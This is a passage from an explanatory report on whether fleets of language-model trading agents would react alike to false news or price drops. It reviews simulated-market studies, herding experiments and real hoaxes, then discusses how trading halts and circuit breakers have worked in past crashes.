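The models were also more alike when forecasting new events. Across all pairs, the correlation was 0.42 for events from before the end of their training data and 0.62 for later ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* suggests that when the models have nothing to remember, they all hedge towards how often such events usually happen. News that moves a market is new almost by definition, so a correlation measured on old events may understate how alike the models' reactions to it would be.

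### Three models and one position

Wang and Saxena measured what a model does with one holding at one moment, whereas a correlation summarizes many situations. The trading agents in their simulation are based on these responses. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Wang and Saxena showed each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. A snapshot gave the stock, the last five minutes of prices, and a position of 300 shares. The snapshots covered every combination of nine price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, three stocks, and two states of the position (just bought, or already down 3%), each with and without the unsourced report of an investigation. They asked for a single order to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

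As in the opening example, the headline made DeepSeek's and Google's models sell every time and OpenAI's models sell in 77% of cases. The models could have sold 50 or 100 shares and waited for more information, but when they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their holding. A fleet's total sales depend as much on the amount each agent sells as on how many agents sell. If 400 agents each sold a third of their holding, they would put 40,000 shares on the market instead of 120,000.

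The content of the headline made little difference. Wang and Saxena replaced the headline about the investigation with one about a cut in the company's forecasts or the resignation of its chief executive. They also tried a longer prompt in which analysts summarize the market and a risk manager urges caution. For every combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek's model sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and OpenAI's in at least 20. With no headline, the longer prompt led to a sale in only four or five of 27. If one model makes the final decision, a design with several analysts and a risk manager is therefore likely to react to bad news in the same way as a single prompt, though it may look more deliberative.

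Giving the agents different types of client made their decisions somewhat less alike. Wang and Saxena told the models that the client was a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. Averaged over the five, sales on the headline fell from 100% to 67% for DeepSeek's model and from 77% to 53% for OpenAI's, because the agents for the saver and the value investor did not sell. Evidently, different instructions can make agents on the same model less alike, provided that the instructions call for different actions in the situation that arises. Clients with different goals can still require the same action, as the saver and the value investor did here.

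Correlation can completely miss this kind of similarity. Suppose 400 agents on OpenAI's model each independently have a 77% chance of selling on the headline. Within that one event, the correlation between agents is zero, but about 308 of them sell. The share of agents that act is therefore the relevant measure for a single headline.

### Four real hoaxes

Wang and Saxena also showed the models four false reports that had moved real share prices. The oldest was a fake press release from 2000 that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. The others were the 2013 tweet from the hacked Associated Press (AP) account, a fake 2022 tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In the AP tweet, they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". The table gives the share of decisions in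 which each model sold.

| Hoax | OpenAI's model | DeepSeek's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon report | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

OpenAI's model held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation, as a careful trader would. Its caution on these two hoaxes would not have predicted its behavior on the others. It sold every time on the press release, which was equally false, and usually sold on the report of an investigation, which named no source. It may treat a claim about a company's own affairs as more credible than a claim about an explosion.

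Mixing models would have helped with some of these reports. In a fleet split equally among the three models, about two thirds of the agents would have sold on the AP tweet and about 40% on the Eli Lilly tweet. But on the press release, the mixed fleet would have sold as completely as a fleet running any one model.

Google's model sold in 28% of decisions when the AP tweet kept its original wording, which named Obama, and in 96% when the name was changed to "the President". In 98 of the 116 replies where it did not sell on the original wording, it named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. The model had apparently recognized a famous event from its training data and had not judged whether the claim was plausible. An attacker would write a new hoax, so a developer who tests an agent on famous ones could badly overestimate how well it resists new ones.

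### The same advice on ordinary days

A crash requires agents to sell together, but models also tend to agree in calm markets. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations separately from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. When all three recommended a trade in the same stock on the same day, they all recommended buying in 97% of cases in calm markets and 96% after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote was right 60% of the time, compared with the 65% that Zhang calculates for independent voters of the same accuracy.

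These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Zhang counted only recommendations to buy or sell, so the comparison leaves out any day on which a model recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27% of its calls, far more often than Claude (2%) or Gemini (8%). Few of those sell recommendations can have come on days when all three models recommended a trade, so on most days when DeepSeek recommended selling, at least one other model must have recommended holding or given no answer. The agreement also almost guarantees a high error correlation, since three recommendations to buy the same stock are right or wrong together. In a different task, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, which is still few but less extreme.

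Three models that all recommend technology shares pose no immediate danger. But if many clients follow their advice, the clients end up with the same holdings, as the hedge funds did before August 2007, and a later shock will hit all of them.

### Copying less, but reacting alike

The Federal Reserve experiments suggest that AI agents would make markets less prone to herding. Despite the apparent contradiction, these results are consistent with the rest of this evidence when we consider where each agent gets its information.

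Suppose that eight agents play the Federal Reserve game, that the asset is worth nothing, and that every agent follows its signal exactly, as the models nearly always did when news was uncertain. If each agent gets its own signal, each has a 30% chance of getting a misleading white one, and the chance that all eight buy by mistake is 0.3 to the eighth power, or about one in 15,000. If they all share one signal, that chance is 30%. The agents behave the same way in both cases, and none copies another.

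Following their own information therefore keeps agents from acting alike only if that information differs from one agent to the next. Hansen and Lee designed their game to study copying, and the 2025 version of their paper explicitly leaves aside the risk that many firms will use the same models. The 2026 version notes that if traders also use AI to interpret the news (in the game, to decide whether a signal is white or blue), their signals may become more alike and the market more correlated. Wang and Saxena's agents were in roughly that position, since they all received the same headline and a model interpreted it.

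Ignoring other people's trades can make a false headline more dangerous. If a company is reportedly under investigation but its large, well-informed shareholders are not selling, that is evidence that the report is wrong. An agent that ignores their trades cannot use that evidence.

How much models copy each other also depends on the task. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents running on 13 models choose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. On every model, seeing these counts shifted the agents' choices. In most cases, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

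People shifted much less in the 2006 experiment on which this one was based. By the measure Hashemi and colleagues used, the language models' average departure from independent choices was about nine times as large as people's when the songs were in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs came first. People's choices also moved back towards the better-liked songs over time in 15 of 16 groups, while the models' choices did so only erratically. More capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were ordered by popularity. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to and downloaded songs, while the models read the lyrics of different ones, but this doesn't affect the comparison between agents with and without the counts.

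The models may have behaved differently in the trading game because they rely on whichever figure in the prompt is easiest to turn into a decision. In the trading game, that was the signal's stated accuracy of 70%, which gives a value for the asset in one step. The songs came with popularity counts but no such accuracy figure. This explanation is only a guess, and the evidence from trading tasks is mixed. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated stock market in which agents learned how many others were using each trading style. Agents on one of the four models, Qwen, switched to the majority's style on weaker evidence that it worked better (p = 0.04). The other three showed no significant tendency to herd. Even if no model tended to herd, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of the four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

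A popularity count is a shared signal that the agents change with every choice, so it can create a feedback loop even without a price. If a broker showed its agents a list of the day's most-bought shares, they would be in much the same position as the agents that chose songs.

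## Simulated markets with hundreds of language-model agents

In a simulated market, the agents' trades move the price, and the agents see the new price before they decide again. In most of the experiments in the last section, the agents' trades could not affect prices. Researchers can also run the same simulated hour many times, with and without the agents, which they can't do with a real event such as the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

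Three simulations are directly relevant to agent fleets. Their results seem to conflict on whether a wider range of models would make markets safer, but the simulated markets are very different.

| | Ross and colleagues | Wang and Saxena | Kohli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trades | Language models and random traders | Agents and value traders | Agents that manage clients' savings |
| How agents decide | A language model answers every round | Probabilities measured on real models | Fixed formulas |
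| Assets | One share | One share | 20 shares and cash |
| Time step | One round | One second | One day |
| What moves the price | The average order per agent | Net orders, more strongly in volatile minutes | The square root of orders not yet absorbed |
| Shock | Changes in true value, false commentary | False headline, large outside sales | Resampled daily returns of real shares |

### Agents that know roughly what a share is worth

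In Ross and colleagues' market, one share trades for 100 rounds. It is worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Language models, all from one family in any given run, trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Each round, a model sees the price, its recent path, its own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the share's true value. It then chooses how many shares to buy or sell, and the price changes:

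new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

The constant δ is larger in a thinner market.

Suppose each agent orders k shares for every dollar between value and price. Each round then closes a fraction kδ of the gap. If that fraction is 0.3, a $20 gap shrinks to $14 after one round and $9.80 after two. If half the agents trade at random instead, their orders roughly cancel out and the fraction drops to 0.15.

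The average gap between price and true value fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the gap was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.5 shares per dollar of gap and left an average gap of $1.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 1.15 shares and left $2.10. Acting alike helps in this market because the agents all push the price towards its true value.

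Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, the models still kept the price closer to value than noise traders did. In other runs, the researchers used all eight comments to tell agents that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. In these runs, the average error rose with the models' share of the market. With no noise traders, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders.

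With the generic comments, every order moved the price towards its true value. With the false ones, 68% of the Gemini model's orders did, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and only 42% of Sonnet's. (The false valuation may not explain the whole error. If random orders leave the price near $100, the noise traders' average error is about $10, so the models' was $50 to $70. Pricing the share 30% too low would produce an error of only about $31.)

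Both results depend on the estimate of value in the prompt. An agent with this estimate can trade correctly just by comparing two numbers, but real agents have no such number. The false commentary was also stronger than ordinary bad news, because in every round it directly contradicted the estimate and included instructions on what to do instead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared text can make agents that stabilize a market destabilize it, but weak evidence about how often real news would do so. Each condition had only three runs.

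### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena's agents never see an estimate of value. Their simulation, the source of the opening example, covers one hour in steps of one second. Each second, the price changes by this amount:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The noise is usually about a cent. The other settings match the opening example. Each agent has 300 shares and a 240-second cycle, price impact rises with the last minute's volatility, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of discount. In a calm market, these traders remove about 3% of any discount each second. Each agent buys or sells with the probability that Wang and Saxena measured for its model, given the headline, the last five minutes' price change and its own profit or loss.

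Each setting was run 50 times, and a price fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. The false headline hardly moves the price in a market without agents. With agents running DeepSeek's model, crashes go from rare to certain as the number of agents grows from 100 to 300. The middle column below shows how far the price would have to fall for value traders to buy as much as the agents sell, if the agents' sales arrived at an even rate.

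| Agents | Discount at which purchases match sales | Runs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.46 | 2% |
| 150 | $2.19 | 30% |
| 200 | $2.92 | 92% |
| 300 | $4.38 | 100% |
| 400 | $5.83 | 100% |

With steady sales, only the fleet of 400 would sell fast enough to push the price down by $5. Smaller fleets crash the market because their sales raise measured volatility, which thins the market and makes later sales move the price further. One agent's sale is enough to start this loop, since it lowers a calm price by about 12 times the usual noise. When Wang and Saxena removed the loop by holding price impact constant, 200 agents never crashed the market and 400 always did.

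The crash rates for OpenAI's and Google's models were within eight percentage points of these. With 400 agents, the clients lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping their shares, and with 800 agents they lost 10.5%. The real hoaxes had similar effects when the models had sold in response to them. After the Emulex press release, 200 agents using any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs. After the AP tweet, 300 agents using DeepSeek's or Google's model crashed it in every run, but agents using OpenAI's model had no effect.

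Without a headline, the agents can only react to prices. Wang and Saxena tested this by having an outside seller sell 220,000 shares in five minutes. On its own, this sale lowers the price by 9.2%. The fall grows to 13.8% with 200 agents on DeepSeek's model, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. The formula for total falls in the theory section gives feedback gains of roughly 0.33, 0.47 and 0.61 for these three cases. The gain grows more slowly than the number of agents, probably because an agent that has sold its shares cannot sell them again.

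The results for price shocks are less certain than those for the headline. Each selling probability is estimated from nine answers from a model, and some models sold on price alone in only a few of them. Wang and Saxena therefore redrew the nine answers at random 30 times and repeated the simulation. For the outside crash with 400 agents on DeepSeek's model, most results stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the milder sell program, which lowers the price by only 2.6% on its own, caused a flash crash in anywhere from 0% to 100% of runs with 800 agents on Google's model, depending on the redraw. Determining whether that group of agents is dangerous would require many more answers from the model.

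### Mixed models, mixed clients and deeper markets

Wang and Saxena also split the fleet equally among the three models. This barely affected the headline crash, because all three models sell on that headline. The crash still occurred in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400. The outside crash became milder, at 12.8% instead of 17.3%.

The mixed fleet did only about as well as the average of the single-model fleets. With 400 agents on a single model, the outside crash reached 17.3% for DeepSeek's, 10.8% for Google's and 9.2% for OpenAI's, an average of 12.4%. Mixing helped because it replaced some of the agents that sell on falling prices with agents that don't, but a fleet running only on OpenAI's model would have been safer still. Mixing limits the risk for people who don't know in advance which model will behave badly.

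Giving the agents the five types of client from the last section had mixed results. After the headline, 200 agents on DeepSeek's model now crashed the market in only 4% of runs, but 400 agents still crashed it in every run. Agents on OpenAI's model had previously ignored price moves, but now those acting for a momentum trader sold as prices fell. With 400 agents on that model, the sell program caused a flash crash in every run, up from none.

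The number of agents needed to crash the market grows roughly in proportion to its depth. Wang and Saxena made the market two, five and ten times deeper by increasing value traders' demand and reducing price impact. When they multiplied the 300 agents by the same factor, the market still crashed in 96% to 100% of runs. They point out that the 1,500 agents needed at five times the depth are only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, equal to nearly a fifth of the total in those accounts.

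### Risk rules that sell everything

Kohli's simulation covers days instead of seconds. Its 20 shares follow daily returns resampled from those of real S&P 500 companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades also move prices. Each agent's view of each share comes partly from its model provider, and the agent adjusts its client's portfolio to match that view. The agents also follow automatic risk rules. Half have a volatility target, and 30% have a rule that halves the client's holdings of shares once the portfolio is 15% below its peak.

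An agent whose views shift in favor of one share over another might sell $5 of the second and buy $5 of the first, which leaves the market as a whole about where it was. A risk rule can make the agent sell some of every share it holds. If a client has $60 of every $100 in shares and a volatility target of 12%, a rise in measured volatility to 18% makes the agent cut the holding by a third, to $40. Every agent with such a rule sees the same volatility, so they sell together. Their sales move prices, which raises measured volatility further.

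Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days, and reports the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. That fall is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. These falls are small compared with a flash crash, but they add to whatever the market would have done without the agents. When Kohli replayed the crash of early 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they made the market's lowest point slightly higher because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom.

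To see what constant automation adds, Kohli compared these agents with an older robo-adviser that holds identical views and follows the same risk rules. The robo-adviser reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates, and ignores small portfolio drifts. Falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the agents as with the robo-adviser, depending on the agents' share of the market. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79 across three runs, so its size is uncertain. The comparison also changes several things at once, including how often agents check risk and how quickly they trade.

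Spreading clients across providers made no measurable difference. Going from one provider with 80% of clients to ten equal providers changed the measure by 0.2%, with a margin of five percentage points, mainly because the risk rules stay the same whichever model forms the views.

A second reason is the square-root rule for price impact, which Kohli applies to the net total of orders in a share that the market has not yet absorbed. Selling nine units of a share with no outstanding orders lowers its price by three. But if agents with the same views have already bought 25 units of one share and sold 25 of another, selling nine units of each takes the first from 5 above its normal price to 4 above, and the second from 5 below to about 5.8 below, an average fall of only 0.9. Shared views can thus reduce the average fall in prices when agents sell across the whole market. This effect largely disappeared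 when Kohli made price impact linear, but even then, greater concentration did not make market-wide falls measurably worse.

When Kohli gave agents different risk rules, varying their volatility targets, loss thresholds and related settings, the agents' market-wide falls shrank by 52%. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the falls by 65%. When every agent used the 15% loss rule instead, the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero, probably because clients with different amounts in shares already reach that loss at different times.

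### An index of fragility

A supervisor cannot see each agent's rules, so Kohli built a fragility index from totals that supervisors could in principle collect:

fragility index = price impact × volatility × √(variability of agents' net trading) / (1 − g)

The top line measures how far the agents' combined trades are likely to move the market. If the variability of their trading quadruples, the index doubles. The feedback gain g comes from estimates of how much prices move on days when agents sell and how much agents sell after prices fall.

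Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, each lasting five years. The test used the index from the first half of each period to forecast the agents' market-wide falls in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and checked it on the other 80, where the index explained 56% of the variation. The agents' share of the market alone explained 23%, the correlation of their views 12%, and the concentration of providers none.

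Leaving out the feedback gain made no difference, because the square-root rule kept the gain small in these economies. In these tests, the index forecast the damage from large, synchronized trades, but it remains unproven as a warning of a runaway loop. Its formula also has the same square-root form as the simulated price rule, which gives it an advantage it might not have in a real market. Kohli advises re-estimating the index once data on agents' actual trades exist.

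### Would a wider range of models help?

Ross and colleagues doubt that using models from more companies would help because, as the last section described, sharing a provider did not predict how similar two models' trades were. Models from different companies may not be different at all. Their simulated markets each contained one model family, so they did not test a mixture. Kohli argues that even if providers' models had entirely independent views, the shared risk rules would still cause everything to be sold at once.

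Part of the disagreement comes from the number of assets. In a market with one stock, agents that share a negative view can only sell that stock, which amounts to a market-wide sale. With 20 stocks, most changes of view move money from one stock to another. Kohli made agents wrongly pessimistic for five days and found that a shared view can still hurt the whole market if it is about the whole market. When the error affected every provider's model, the market fell by about 1.2% no matter how clients were spread across providers. Variety gives good protection when only a single model fails. When the error affected only the largest provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

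The other part of the disagreement depends on whether a formula or the language model determines when to sell as prices fall. Kohli assumes a formula that is the same for every provider. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the language model decides, and different models react very differently to falling prices. Choosing a model for such a fleet also means choosing its risk rule, so a provider's market share would affect market-wide selling after all. Kohli's result applies better to firms that keep risk rules in separate software, and Wang and Saxena's to firms that let the model decide.

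Mixing models can also change how each of them behaves. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset worth 60. (Maxime Saxena, the lead researcher, is not Wang's co-author.) The forecasts themselves determine the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If the average forecast rises by 1, the price rises by about 0.95, so the agents' forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. With six copies of the same model, the outcome was almost always the same from run to run. Five of the 15 models tested formed bubbles, in which the price stayed above five times the asset's value for several rounds.

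Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles in single-model markets. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, some after a long calm period. When the other five agents ran on a bubble-prone model, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each began by forecasting a price of 60, then switched to following the trend because that gave better forecasts. Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the other agents and made the price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini earned less and dampened them. A firm that tests a model only among copies of itself would not see how it behaves alongside other models.

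Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, report equally uneven results from a market where agents submit bids and offers for a share worth 14. With 20 copies of DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at 14, while with GPT-4o Mini it was typically off by about 10. A market split between the two did much better than GPT-4o Mini alone. But some other pairs did as badly as the worse of their two models, which suggests that speculative agents can draw steadier ones into overpaying. Llama 3.1 70B produced some of the worst bubbles, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, produced almost none.

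Whether agents' owners would choose variety for their own benefit depends on what the market rewards. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied the Minority Game, in which players choose one of two sides at the same time and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose that most players run on a weaker model and lean towards one side with probability 1/2 + e. Players on a stronger model spot the lean and choose the other side with probability q. They win until there are so many of them that their side becomes the crowded one, which happens when their share of the players exceeds:

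critical share = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

With e at 0.1 and q at 0.8, that is a quarter. In a pilot with 11 agents, a single player using Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than those using the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared when two or three players used the stronger model, and when six used it, they did worse than the rest. Chong and colleagues tested only this pair of models, and the single player's advantage was noisy.

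An investor looking for bargains is in a similar position, because an asset stops being cheap once everyone has spotted it. But during a bank run or a wave of forced sales, people do better by leaving with the crowd or just ahead of it. Owners therefore have some reason to want a different model from other owners in calm markets, but much less reason during a crash, when a common reaction does the most damage.

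### What the simulated markets take for granted

Every crash in these simulations depends on how deep the market is and who buys when prices fall, and researchers had to assume both. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, price impact rises to represent buyers leaving, as they did in May 2010, but the value traders never run out of money and their demand at a given discount never shrinks.

The table shows how much the deepest fall in the outside crash depends on that demand, with no agents and with 400 agents running on DeepSeek's model.

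| Value traders' demand | No agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| As assumed | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Double | 4.6% | 8.6% |

The same fleet can produce a fall of 9% or 32%, so we can't infer much about any real stock from the figures of 200 or 300 agents. Within each row, the agents make the fall 1.7 to 1.9 times as deep, which is a steadier result. Such a comparison is more likely to carry over to real stocks, though it may not. For the milder sell program, the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 3.5.

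Kohli's simulation has no individual buyers and represents the rest of the market only as a rule for price impact, so nobody can buy when shares become cheap or sell ahead of agents whose rules they have worked out. Those two omissions would bias the results in opposite directions. The agents' share of the market is an assumption, because nobody has the data to measure it.

Assumptions about the traders matter just as much. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) simulates Bitcoin futures trading with trend followers, buyers of dips, market makers and random traders. A language model, shown data from real Bitcoin crashes, suggested how aggressively each group should trade and how readily it should withdraw. Crashes occurred in 17.6% of runs with these settings, compared with 0.8% when the settings were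 drawn at random from broad ranges. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions about causes to the simulator.

Researchers often check a simulated market by testing whether it has the statistical features of a real one. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 language-model investors that reproduced two such features, frequent extreme price moves and spells of high volatility. Matching these features is a weak test of how agents behave in a crash, because Kohli's market has them with no agents in it. Adding agents that manage 15% of that market raises its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%. A simulation could therefore match the ordinary statistics and still be badly wrong about the agents' effect on the worst days.

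The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building their own simulation, which BIS announced on 4 June 2026. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will put portfolio managers that follow fixed rules and others that run on language models in the same controlled conditions, and look for what makes their decisions more or less correlated. Among other things, it will examine how the language models respond to constraints over time, which could help settle whether models from different providers cut risk in the same way when no formula forces them to. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published no results on its project page.

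## Circuit breakers: halting trading or halting the agents

A circuit breaker can halt trading for everyone or only for the agents. For example, an exchange might suspend trading in a share for five minutes, while a broker might block only its agents' orders. US exchanges have had market-wide breakers since 1988, and the evidence on whether they help is mixed. Wang and Saxena tried both approaches in their simulated market, and halting only the agents worked much better.

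### How a halt can break the loop

In the simulated headline crash, the agents sell faster than value traders buy, so a halt could help just by giving buyers time to arrive. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, explain why trading itself can go wrong when orders surge. Traders cannot make their orders depend on everything they would want to know, such as how many other people are about to sell, so prices can end up far from where they would be if everyone had that information.

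Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $92 in a minute, and an investor thinks it is worth $97. A market order, which executes immediately at the best available price, might cost $90 or $99 by the time it reaches the exchange. A limit order at $92 avoids overpaying, but it may execute just as worse news arrives. The investor may sensibly do nothing, and without such buyers the price keeps falling. If the exchange halts trading, collects orders from both sides and matches them at a single price, the investor can offer up to $97 and pay the same price as the other buyers.

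A halt can also reduce forced selling. Traders who have borrowed to buy shares must put up more money when prices fall, and in a fast fall the broker may sell their shares before the money arrives. Subrahmanyam notes in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, that a pause gives these traders time to pay. More buyers and fewer forced sales both lower the feedback gain.

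### Selling before the halt

A halt also stops people from selling, so some will try to sell before it begins. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that these early sales can make price swings larger. Traders may also move to a smaller market, which then becomes more volatile.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this rush in more detail. Suppose trading will halt when the market is down 7%, and it is already down 6%. An investor who would keep $60 of every $100 in shares if they could sell at any time may want only $50 in shares if they could soon be unable to sell. When many investors sell the extra $10, the market moves closer to the limit, which gives others more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect. It adds to the feedback gain when the gain may already be high.

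Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they found that volatility, trading and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the market approached a breaker. This fits the magnet effect, but a market near its limit has already fallen a long way, and volatility tends to be high after large falls anyway. The model in *Circuit breakers and market runs* shows that investors may also rush to sell just to get ahead of one another, even when they expect no halt.

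European data suggest the opposite. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large trading venues. Trading slowed and volatility fell as prices neared the limit, and falling prices began to recover before the interruption. The results were the same whether or not traders knew where the limit was.

The length of the halt could explain the difference. In Chen and colleagues' model, investors rush to sell because they fear being stuck for an extended period. Being locked in until the next day can be far more costly than being unable to sell for a couple of minutes, so short halts should cause much less of a rush.

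Evidence on what happens after a halt is discouraging but hard to interpret. Subrahmanyam's review describes a study that compared New York trading halts in single shares with similar price moves in the same shares that did not lead to a halt. After the halts, trading was heavier for three days and volatility was higher for one. But the exchange often called these halts because of important news, which could itself have caused the extra trading. Subrahmanyam concluded that the research offered no solid evidence that halts reduce volatility or help prices reach the right level.

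It is not known whether language-model agents would rush to sell before a trading halt. Wang and Saxena's market snapshots did not include information about halts, so their simulated agents never sold to avoid one. A model whose training data included the US rules might behave differently if its input showed the market down 6%.

### The US rules

The United States has one breaker for the whole stock market and another, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), for individual shares.

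| Rule | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All shares stop trading for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | All shares stop trading for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| LULD, larger shares | Price stays at the edge of a 5% band for more than 15 seconds | That share stops trading for at least five minutes |
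| LULD, most other shares | Price stays at the edge of a 10% band for more than 15 seconds | That share stops trading for at least five minutes |

Falls of 7% and 13% do not halt the market after 3:25 p.m. The LULD band is centered on the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside it. The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less and towards the end of the day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved LULD in May 2012 to replace simpler single-share breakers it had introduced a month after the 2010 flash crash, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*.

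The market-wide breaker in force in 2010 did not stop that crash. The Dow was down a little over 9% at its lowest point, but the first limit was 10%, and even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. Under the current rule, an equally large fall in the S&P 500 at the same time of day would halt the market.

### Halts in real crashes

On 6 May 2010, trading in E-mini futures paused for five seconds, and prices began to rise soon afterwards. If the pause helped, it probably did so by giving buyers time to return, which would fit Greenwald and Stein's argument. It cannot have held back much selling. At the pace of the crash, about 2,500 contracts would have traded in five seconds. The large sell program aimed for 9% of volume, so it would have sold about 225 of the roughly 40,000 contracts it had left. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which collapsed in the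 next few minutes.

A pause in sterling futures on 7 October 2016 may have made the currency's crash worse. Just after midnight in London, when few people trade sterling, it fell from $1.26 to $1.24 in about 12 seconds. Trading was still fairly orderly, according to BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017). Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused its sterling futures for ten seconds, and the gap between buying and selling prices in the main currency market widened sharply. Within another 26 seconds sterling had traded at $1.1491, almost 9% below its price before the fall.

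The exchange handled only about 5% to 10% of sterling trading, but some automated market makers used its prices to help set their own. Without those prices, they probably found it harder to quote. Some also took cues from other market makers, so one firm's withdrawal could lead to another's. A halt in a small part of the market can therefore drive buyers out of the rest.

It is unclear how much the pause contributed, since BIS could not separate its effect from that of the price fall just before it. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) found that sterling later fell further than the volume of trading would explain. This suggests that buyers had withdrawn, though some may have done so because the staff on duty had lower risk limits. Heavy automatic selling may also explain much of the crash. BIS estimated that banks hedging options and carrying out clients' orders, including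 stop-losses, might have needed to sell up to £3.5 billion as sterling fell, while only a little over £2 billion changed hands on the two main platforms in those ten minutes. The estimated need to sell leveled off at about the price where the fall stopped.

Missing prices also caused trouble on 24 August 2015 in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders judge whether such a fund is cheap by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of those shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Fund prices plunged, and the market had 1,278 trading halts.

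Gerig and Murphy (2016) report in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that LULD paused 302 of the 1,569 funds. Missing share prices were only one cause. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to be paused as the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose order books had thinned the most were five times as likely to be paused as those whose books had thinned the least. Funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to be paused as those that followed it least. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors in a hurry to leave the whole market sell these funds first. LULD treats each fund separately, so a single wave of selling can set off hundreds of halts.

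Limits that are too tight can encourage people to sell quickly. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule after only four trading days. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. In the US, the gap between the first two limits is six points.

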